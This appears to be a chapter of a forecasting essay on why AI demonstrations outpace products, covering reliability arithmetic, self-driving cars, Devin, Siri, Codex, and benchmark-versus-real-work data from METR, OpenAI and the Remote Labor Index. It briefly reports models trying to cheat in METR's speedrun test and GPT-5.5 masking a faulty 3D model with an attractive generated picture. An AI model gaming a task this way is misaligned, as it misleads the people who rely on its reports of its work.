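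Repeated attempts at one task have a similar effect. In 2021 OpenAI reported that Codex, a model that wrote code from a description, solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it solved 70.2%, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. If every problem had been equally hard for Codex, it would have solved practically all of them in 100 attempts, so it had little or no chance on some. A viewer who sees one working program cannot tell how many attempts it took.

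Editing can hide how a system works as well as how often it succeeds. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its model Gemini seemed to watch a person's drawings and hand gestures and comment aloud in real time. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts, and it acknowledged in the video's description that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. The prompt for the scene in which Gemini recognised rock, paper, scissors included a hint that the person was playing a game. Google later released a product that could talk live about what a phone's camera saw, and made it free on Android phones and iPhones in May 2025, about 17 months after the video.

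Human help is harder to spot. Food delivery robots look autonomous on the pavement, but in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts at least three people behind each delivery: one who loads the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who takes over when something goes wrong. He also objects to prepared environments, such as the "homes" in many videos of humanoid robots, which are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people in them. Brooks co-founded a company that put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, so he knows well how they differ from sets, though he also sells robots that compete with humanoids for attention.

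### The arithmetic of long tasks

A long task gives a system many chances to fail. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

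Success in a demonstration of a few steps is therefore weak evidence that a system can complete a job of a hundred. For a 100-step task to be as reliable as a 20-step one, each step has to fail a fifth as often. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel considers a company that runs ten 10-step jobs a day. With 99% reliability per step, a job fails about once a day, and with 99.99%, about once every three months.

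Real agents do not follow this formula closely, partly because they can notice and repair their errors. If an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps corrects four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. How often agents manage this is uncertain. XLANG Lab found that agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery in OSWorld 2.0, which is not encouraging given how many of the tasks they failed. Mungel recommends building repair into the software around the model, which would check each result and retry a limited number of times before handing the job to a person.

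Failures may also share a cause. If all 20 steps depend on a single login that fails 5% of the time, the task succeeds 95% of the time, rather than the 36% expected if the steps failed independently. Uneven success rates lower the result. Nineteen steps at 99.9% and one at 50% give 49%, while twenty steps at the same average rate would give 59%. The definition of a step is also arbitrary, since one person might split a job into 20 steps and another into 200.

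METR's curves give a rough idea of the net effect. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks, while four independent two-hour stretches would give 6%. Much of the difference may come from tasks the model never solves, which lower its average on short tasks without making it less reliable on the long tasks that suit it. The formula gives good reason to doubt a short demonstration, but it doesn't accurately predict how often an agent will finish a particular long job.

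### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Reliability of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, so by his estimate three-quarters of the work remains if the product needs 99.99%.

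If each nine of reliability takes the same effort, as Karpathy claims, the failure rate falls exponentially with effort and forms a straight trend line on a logarithmic scale. His evidence is mainly his own experience. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or 20 to 30 months each, but he was unsure of the number and gave no measurements. Mungel writes more cautiously that each nine "often" takes comparable effort, but also gives no data.

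*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses reports to California's regulator from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, collisions fell from about 10.3 per million miles to 6.0, which is roughly a quarter of a nine. Over the same period, the rate at which cars stopped for help from Waymo's remote staff stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Two quarters are too few to establish a rate of improvement, and a pause in freeway driving changed the mix of roads. Still, the figures suggest that the same engineering effort can improve one kind of reliability without improving another, which is a reason not to treat reliability as a single number.

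METR's formula also leads to evenly spaced nines. Each further nine multiplies the odds of success by about ten, which at a slope of 1 requires the time horizon to grow tenfold. That takes about a year if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This matches Karpathy's even spacing, but only because the formula assumes a particular curve.

Karpathy limits his claim to work where failure can do serious damage, such as driving or production software, and exempts casual programming. Developers can also make a system more reliable by making its task easier. Waymo restricts where its cars may drive and has people available to help them, so its record there does not show how reliable the cars would be elsewhere.

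### Self-driving cars from 1986 to 2026

Self-driving cars have one of the longest gaps between demonstration and product in AI. Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sebastian Thrun* recounts how a Stanford team led by Thrun won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, held by the American military's research agency, DARPA, and came second in DARPA's urban contest in 2007. Thrun then led Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009 and became Waymo in 2016. Karpathy took a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, which he remembers as perfect, and thought a product was very close.

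Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, drew the same conclusion in public, and DSHR's Blog (2025) collects his predictions. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in June 2016 in less than two. That October he promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In March 2018 he thought that self-driving would cover essentially all kinds of driving by the end of 2019. Each target was about one to two years away when he set it.

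A more careful disagreement dates from November 2010, when Timothy B. Lee bet the journalist Ryan Avent $500 that Avent's infant daughter would need to learn to drive. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) reprints the terms. For Avent to win, someone with no licence had to be able to legally get into a car in Washington, DC, on the daughter's 16th birthday in 2026, give an address in Philadelphia, fall asleep and wake up there. The service had to be commercially available, with nobody guiding the car from inside or remotely.

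Lee's reasons were as much legal as technological. According to National Review, he expected juries to make manufacturers pay heavily for any crash, even if their cars were safer than human drivers on average. He expected regulators to be even more cautious, because people fear unfamiliar ways of dying more than familiar ones.

Lee won the bet in March 2026, though his prediction about timing held up better than his reasons. California allowed Waymo and Cruise to run paid services around the clock across San Francisco in August 2023, while the cars were still making obvious mistakes. Days later, one got stuck in wet concrete and about ten others stalled in the street after losing contact with their remote staff. Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, blamed edge cases, the unusual situations that appear too rarely in training data for a system to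 learn them. He argued that no amount of data would cover them all.

Marcus was right about much of the industry. Uber and Lyft had already sold their self-driving units in 2021, and General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. But Waymo, which had offered the public driverless rides since 2020, was about to grow quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026, a doubling roughly every seven months. Growth has since slowed, at least in California, where rides in September 2026 were up 50% from a year earlier, a doubling every 20 months.

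Waymo's service in late 2026 is a real product, but it has limits. It covers 15 metropolitan areas, and the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Nearly half of its miles in California carry no passenger, which raises the cost of each ride. The service also still relies on three groups of people, according to Brooks: customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who come to shut a door left open.

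The 2010 bet involved a drive from Washington to Philadelphia, which is roughly 140 miles. At California's rate of 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, only about half of such trips would finish without one, though freeway miles may need less help than city miles. Even if Waymo had offered the route, Avent would have struggled to claim the money.

A product with a good average record can also lose permission to operate because it handles a rare situation badly. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some had passed stopped school buses, and in May 2026 it suspended service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. It stopped using freeways that month after cars drove into construction zones, and returned at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to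 pass police who were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state barred the company from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crashes per mile had been falling throughout this period.

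Tesla is further behind. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that its driverless taxis all had a driver aboard or following in another car. Federal safety regulators opened an investigation one day after Tesla's Cybercab launched in Austin.

*Self-driving car bets*, a LessWrong post by another person who bet on the technology, denies that forecasters did especially badly here. It argues that most experts had never expected the technology to be ready by 2023, and that the pandemic and other accidents of history could have moved the date by years. This is a fair defence of the experts, but not of Musk or the headlines. In a bet that is still open, the programmer John Carmack has wagered $10,000 that cars able to drive themselves in all conditions will be on sale or for hire in major cities by January 2030, as Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* explains. Jeff Atwood, who writes that blog,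 took the other side, and the fact that one service still cannot use California's freeways favours him.

### Devin and Siri

Software can go from demonstration to product faster. Cognition, an American start-up, presented Devin in March 2024 as an AI software engineer that could complete whole jobs. Critics disputed its early performance claims (Exame, *Startup de IA que escreve código dobra receita em 4 meses*, 2026), and its 14% score on SWE-bench supported their doubts. Cognition made Devin available to all customers that December.

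Cognition's annualised revenue was $492 million by May 2026 and almost $900 million by early September, according to its *Do it all with Devin* (2026). On 3 December Cognition (2026) put it at over $1.4 billion and reported that the bank Citi had given Devin to 14,000 engineers. These are the company's own figures. Exame points out that Cognition has not explained how it calculates annualised revenue, and the company also owns a code editor, Windsurf, which may account for part of the total. Revenue shows that customers find the product worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how often Devin succeeds. Devin also runs partly on other companies' models, which have improved enormously since 2024, and Cognition has largely replaced the system whose demonstration people mocked.

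In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that could search a person's messages and emails and act on what it found, but postponed the release in early 2025. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the new features failed up to a third of the time in Apple's own tests. A success rate as low as two-thirds would still be a good score on many benchmarks, but people would quickly stop trusting an assistant that gave them the wrong address for dinner one time in three.

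Apple released the new Siri in September 2026, 27 months after announcing it. International Business Times' *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* describes it as a beta that users have to switch on, built with Google's Gemini technology and at first available only in English. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* reports that some features have daily limits and that Apple did not offer it on iPhones in the European Union or anywhere in China at launch. Christoffel (2026) used a test version for a month and judged, in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, that it did the main things he had wanted. The announcement thus gave a fair idea of what Siri would eventually do but a poor idea of when.

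### Codex, a demonstration that became everyday use

OpenAI showed Codex turning plain English into working programs in a live demonstration in August 2021. Codex got most problems wrong on its first attempt, but it already powered GitHub Copilot. Copilot opened to everyone in June 2022, and code suggestions like Copilot's became a normal part of programming within a few years.

In April 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for a coding agent, which started badly. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) attributes this to poor Windows support and a worse user experience than Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. By June it had more than 5 million, about a fifth of them knowledge workers other than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*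 reports that the total passed 8 million in July, although that figure includes users of a new product, ChatGPT Work.

Going from 600,000 to 5 million in five months means doubling about every seven weeks. At that rate, 8 million users would become 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, in about 16 months, so the trend line can't be extrapolated far. Huxiu adds that the agent still makes mistakes on complex tasks, which holds it back in heavily regulated industries.

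### Two opposite errors

| System | Shown | Open to the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's self-driving car | about 2014 | 2020, in one area | 6 years |
| Codex, as GitHub Copilot | 2021 | June 2022 | about 1 year |
| Gemini's live camera conversation | December 2023 | May 2025 | 17 months |
| Devin | March 2024 | December 2024 | 9 months |
| Apple's new Siri | June 2024 | September 2026, as a beta | 27 months |

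Someone who expects a product as soon as it is first demonstrated will usually be too early. The gaps between demonstration and product are longer than the table suggests, because it leaves out demonstrations that never led to a product and counts from 2014 for cars. A forecaster impressed by the 1986 truck would have had to wait 34 years for a product.

The opposite error is to dismiss a clumsy system whose failure rate is falling quickly. An observer who tried Codex in 2021 or Devin in 2024 and saw it fail most of the time could have concluded that software agents were decades away. Marcus's 2023 article partly makes this error. His account of edge cases explains Waymo's trouble with construction zones three years later, but it gave readers no reason to expect the service to grow tenfold in the meantime.

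The cost of catching and fixing mistakes helps explain which early systems people adopt. Suppose a person's time on a task is worth *H*, an attempt by the system costs *a*, and checking the result costs *c*. If the person redoes every failure, using the system saves money when its success rate is above (*a* + *c*) ÷ *H*. For a task worth $100, with $5 for the attempt and $15 for the check, the system needs to succeed more than 20% of the time. Programmers could check a line of suggested code in seconds, so Copilot was useful long before it was reliable. A passenger asleep in a self-driving car cannot check its driving, so the car has to be reliable before it is useful in that way.

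This calculation assumes that people catch every failure. If one job in a hundred ends in an unnoticed mistake that costs $10,000, the average loss is $100 a job. The system then adds no value on a task worth $100, even if it is free to run.

### Placing a demonstration on a trend line

Brooks's forecasts avoid the first error by giving demonstrations and products separate dates. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By mid-2026 he had seen no such laboratory demonstration. His gaps rest on his own judgement, but a forecaster can often estimate them from measurements:

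1. Describe the task precisely enough for someone else to repeat it, including the tools, the inputs and any human help.
2. Estimate how long it takes a skilled person, or find a benchmark with similar tasks.
3. Test the system on new tasks of the same kind that the presenter did not choose, and count every attempt.
4. Run an older system on the same tasks to see how fast reliability is improving.
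5. Decide what reliability, price and limits on damage users would need.
6. Extend the trend to that level, give a range of dates, and add time for approval and adoption.

Without the third step, a forecaster knows only that the ability exists, and has no success rate to plot.

As an example, suppose a company shows an agent completing a one-hour office task. An outsider then tries it on 20 similar tasks, and it completes 10. The best estimate of its reliability is 50%, so one hour is its time horizon on this kind of work. METR's formula gives the number of months until the agent reaches a higher reliability on the same tasks, for different slopes and doubling times:

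| Reliability needed | Slope 1, doubling every 3.6 months | Slope 0.6, doubling every 3.6 months | Slope 0.6, doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 months | 19 months | 34 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 40 months | 71 months |
| 99.9% | 36 months | 60 months | 107 months |

The projected times range from under a year to almost nine years, and the reliability users need matters about as much as the pace of progress. The small number of trials matters less. Ten successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, but in the first column that uncertainty shifts the time to reach 99% by only about five months either way.

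The calculation extends METR's curve well beyond the success rates where anyone has checked it, and it uses rates measured mostly on software tasks. An older system's results on the same office tasks would be a better guide to the pace, even if the test had only 20 tasks. The range also leaves out approval, which can be slow to come and can be withdrawn. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and a year later California ordered it off them.

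## How measured capability compares with real work

Forecasters have mostly had to guess how well benchmark scores predict performance on ordinary work. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often its agents succeed at jobs its own researchers give them, which can now be compared with the scores. Real jobs are messier than benchmark tasks because, as Lee explains, they often depend on other jobs, have goals that change along the way, and produce results whose quality colleagues disagree about.

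### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for research tasks of two lengths, measured by how long a person would need to complete them.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI described its method in an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September. An AI agent reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably overstates the agents' performance, since outcomes are more likely to be unclear in work that depends on judgement. In that first set of data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.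 The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. They also come from a revised method, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, so the two posts' figures don't form one series.

Results vary widely around the averages. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give more of OpenAI's breakdown, in which some categories may overlap.

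| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Because success rates differ so much between types of work, the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of jobs writing code for finished models. Its average is 36% if monitoring makes up a fifth of its work and 52% if monitoring makes up half. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. According to the September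 post, technical help and monitoring were among the uses that grew most between January and August, and they have the two highest success rates in the table. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the doubling from 23% to 46% this shift explains.

Agents can be useful even when their success rate is low. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. But researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and only the pre-training team described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra together with Codex.

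According to Naam, Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it shows a level but not a growth rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some components of the company's AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

### Naam's 16 minutes

Naam estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and nine from Google's. He then works out the 80% time horizons implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that five points equal one doubling of the horizon. These are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of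 METR's chart predicts.

It may seem impossible that agents finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks but reach 80% only on tasks of 16 minutes. Both can be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, which in METR's formula means a shallow slope. Place OpenAI's two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The October rates of 46% and 35% then give a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, or 133 minutes. The 80% horizon is

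133 ÷ 4^(1/0.66) ≈ 133 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 16 minutes.

The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's data upwards and this calculation does not. It also depends heavily on the rate for the longer tasks. If that rate were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be less than 10. The 46% comes from tasks that researchers gave to agents, while the 16 minutes in this calculation comes from extending a curve to tasks about ten times shorter than the ones it was based on.

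### Testing the adjustments

Naam raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible assignments, and because agents' tools can fail. He says these uncertainties barely affect his conclusions. One could check this by assuming that some share of assignments is impossible for any agent and fitting the same curve to the rest.

| Share of assignments assumed impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
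|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

His conclusion about the level holds even if a fifth of assignments were impossible, since 44 minutes would still be about a twelfth of the nine hours that the index implies. His conclusion about growth is much less secure, because the same assumption cuts the doubling time from 19 months to 6. These figures can't prove that the gap is stable either, because they run from March to October, whereas his start in June, and each curve passes through only two points.

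Nobody has measured what share of OpenAI's assignments is impossible. Having people attempt them would be a useful check. On METR's longer tasks, people with the right skills failed almost half of their attempts, so an 80% success rate may be a higher standard than many employees would meet on messy work. But a manager deciding whether to hand an assignment to an agent cannot remove the impossible ones first, so the unadjusted rate is the right one for that decision.

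The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. The nine-hour figure was converted from index points rather than measured, and the conversion rule probably overstates horizons for recent models. The longest 80% horizon that Naam quotes from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The gap does not result from his choice of 80%, though, because at 50% OpenAI's data give 2.2 hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in METR's tests, an 18-fold difference.

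Much of the remaining difference may arise because METR and OpenAI define an hour of work differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for such a person, nine hours on METR's scale could be as little as 53 minutes on OpenAI's, roughly three times Naam's 16 minutes. Naam knowingly counts this difference as part of the gap, which is fair to readers who take "a nine-hour task" to mean nine hours of their own staff's time. But a difference in units should stay about the same size as models improve, so it can't explain a growing gap.

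### Code that passes the tests

Another way to compare benchmarks with real work is to have people review output that a test has also graded. METR did this with the software repairs in SWE-bench. According to the programming blog emptysqua.re, METR found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes broke the project's conventions, some damaged unrelated code, and some didn't really fix the bug. A model that scores 60% would therefore produce an acceptable change on its first try about 30% of the time. The blog adds that changes written by people often need several rounds of review with maintainers, so a model might do better after feedback.

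If maintainers reject a constant share of the changes that pass the tests, the time horizon shrinks by a larger factor the more reliability users want. Suppose they accept half, whatever the task length, and the odds of passing halve each time task length doubles (a slope of 1). For 40% of all changes to be acceptable, 80% must pass the tests, which requires tasks a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. For 45%, 90% must pass, and the tasks must be a ninth as long as that horizon. No more than half of the changes can be acceptable, however short the tasks are.

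METR also measured how much AI helps people with their work. In July 2025 it published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them about 20% faster.

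The trial tested models from early 2025 on people who were already fast, which left AI little time to save. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up whose raw results pointed towards a speed-up, though the confidence intervals still included no effect. METR did not trust these estimates because some developers didn't want to work without AI and had declined to take part or held back tasks, so the tasks on which AI helped most were probably missing. It thought that developers were likely gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier. The two results show a change of direction but don't give a reliable slope for a trend line.

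### What people and agents achieve for the same money

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the amount of money at which an AI agent and a person produce the same improvement. Agents are the better buy only below that amount. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes the first test, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

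METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. Six models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

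At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a person's work. That is surprisingly close to what time horizons would suggest for models of that generation, given how far OpenAI's internal figures fall short. The speedrun is a real project, but its runs are timed, so an agent can try an idea and see immediately whether it worked. The result fits the view that the gap between measured capability and real work is small where work is easy to check. Still, although the maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, he or she described most as minor parameter changes. The models also tried to cheat several times.

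Past $3,300, additional spending on an agent achieved less than the same spending on a person. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of effort into the whole project, so the agents' part was tiny. The test also left out people working with agents, the most common arrangement in practice. METR expects a person who chooses well when to use an agent to outperform either one alone, but its earlier studies found that people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

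### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on work that clients had already paid professionals to do. Its 240 projects were worth $600 on average and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs at pro quality* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 16.1% rate on 218 projects, the only ones evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. Its rate would be 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

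When an agent succeeds on 16.1% of projects and the client pays a person to redo every failure, the agent saves money on an average project only if running it and checking the result cost less than about $97. Costs that low are possible for a web page but much harder to achieve for a building plan, which someone has to open in specialist software and inspect.

The researchers also tried replacing their human evaluators with AI judges. The judges ranked the models correctly but put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8's two and a half times too high. In one case, GPT-5.5 made a faulty 3D model of a building but used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of it, so the faults were visible only to someone who opened the 3D file. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether its researchers' tasks had succeeded. It counted only tasks with a known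 outcome, which should limit such errors, but the 46% may still be too high.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one in four of the professionals' real assignments in a test from the University of California, Berkeley. That is a higher share than on the Remote Labor Index, which also uses real assignments, but the two tests differ in their tasks and scoring, so the gap is weak evidence of progress.

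### A constant gap or a growing one

If real work always lagged benchmarks by the same factor, a forecaster could add a fixed delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. If a fifth of assignments are impossible, the gap is 12-fold and the delay about 13 months. Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. But if the gap is growing, any fixed delay will eventually be too short.

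OpenAI's four percentages support either answer, depending on how much reliability a user needs. Fitting METR's curve to each month without assuming any impossible assignments gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

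The length of real work tasks that agents could complete with a 35% success rate kept pace with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but the length they could complete with an 80% success rate hardly grew. Agents got much better at long tasks and only slightly better at avoiding failure on short ones, as one would expect if some failures come from vague instructions, broken tools or missing information that a better model can't supply.

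Extending these figures gives very different dates for when agents will complete 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The odds of success on those tasks rose 2.9-fold in seven months, and at that pace agents would reach 80% around August 2027. The 80% horizon, at 19 months per doubling, would take until early 2032 to grow from 16 minutes to 2.8 hours. Neither trend can continue for long. Extending the first for both groups of tasks would have agents doing better on longer tasks than on shorter ones by the end of 2027. The second assumes that the failures holding down the 80% horizon will remain as hard to fix as they were in 2026.

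The Remote Labor Index points towards the earlier date. The odds of success on its projects rose 7.5-fold in about eight months, and at that rate the best agent would reach a 50% success rate in another 6.6 months, early in 2027. This extrapolation rests on only two data points, the second of which is one model's record score. But human judges assessed a fixed set of projects, so changes in what people delegate cannot explain the rise.

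For tasks of a few hours whose results are easy to check, and for users who can tolerate frequent failures, the evidence fits a roughly constant gap between benchmark results and real work, so the benchmark trend delayed by 12 to 18 months is a reasonable forecast. Where users need success at least four times out of five, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to both the level and the pace of progress on real work. It is safer to extend the trend in success rates on the work itself and give a range of several years. The range would narrow if a company kept a fixed sample of real assignments, reran them on old and new models every few months, and had some of its own staff attempt them too.

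## When a trend bends

Most of the forecasts so far extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which assumes that the present rate of growth will last. A trend can bend down when progress reaches a limit, or up when progress speeds up further progress.

### Three curves through the same points

Suppose the best model's time horizon is 10 minutes in year 0 and then 40, 160 and 640 minutes in the next three years. Three curves pass close to all four points:

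- An exponential that doubles every six months, 10 × 4^*t*.
- An S-curve, 3,000 ÷ (1 + 312.5 × 4.3^(−*t*)), which flattens towards a ceiling of 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours.
- A faster-than-exponential curve that starts at 10.7 minutes. Its first doubling takes 6.8 months and each later doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

| Year | Measured | Exponential | S-curve | Faster than exponential |
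|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 41 | 37 |
| 2 | 160 | 160 | 168 | 148 |
| 3 | 640 | 640 | 608 | 682 |
| 4 | | 2,560 | 1,567 | 3,839 |
| 5 | | 10,240 | 2,474 | 27,834 |

Through year 3, every curve is within 8% of every measurement. METR's uncertainty interval for a single model often runs from half the estimate to double it, so these measurements are too imprecise to choose among the curves. In year 5, the highest forecast is 11 times the lowest.

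The S-curve's ceiling is just as hard to estimate. A ceiling ten times higher, with slightly slower early growth, fits the four points even better and moves the turning point, where the curve is halfway to its ceiling, from year 3.9 to year 5.7. The faster curve's doubling times shrink so steadily that even infinitely many of them add up to only 136 months. The horizon would then be infinite, so the curve can only describe progress for a limited time.

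An S-curve gains the most minutes per year at its turning point, but by then its percentage growth has fallen to half its original rate. The line on a logarithmic chart therefore starts to bend well before the turning point.

### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's trend was already bending. They fitted an S-curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and placed its turning point at 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but placed its turning point far in the future.

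Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a close fit. METR's straight line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve minimises errors in minutes. The researchers compared several curves by their mean squared error in minutes, and the square root of that figure gives a typical miss:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
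| Product of two S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product of two flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

A five-minute error is trivial for GPT-5, whose horizon in that data was 138 minutes, but it is nearly as large as GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes. The comparison therefore favours curves that closely fit the last few models. The researchers say it isn't fair, since the curves were built to minimise different errors. They also tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and their product models have more parameters than METR's line. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible and that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and did not claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own.

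The product of two S-curves is the more interesting model because it includes a reason for the bend. It treats an AI system's horizon as its base ability multiplied by a gain from reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, reasoning kept the overall line rising after base ability had begun to flatten, and growth will end unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

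The researchers also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially until the first turning point, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last. This fits their account of future progress better than it fits the recent past, because METR's measured doubling time shortened after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up only because it switches on the reasoning gain when reasoning models appear.

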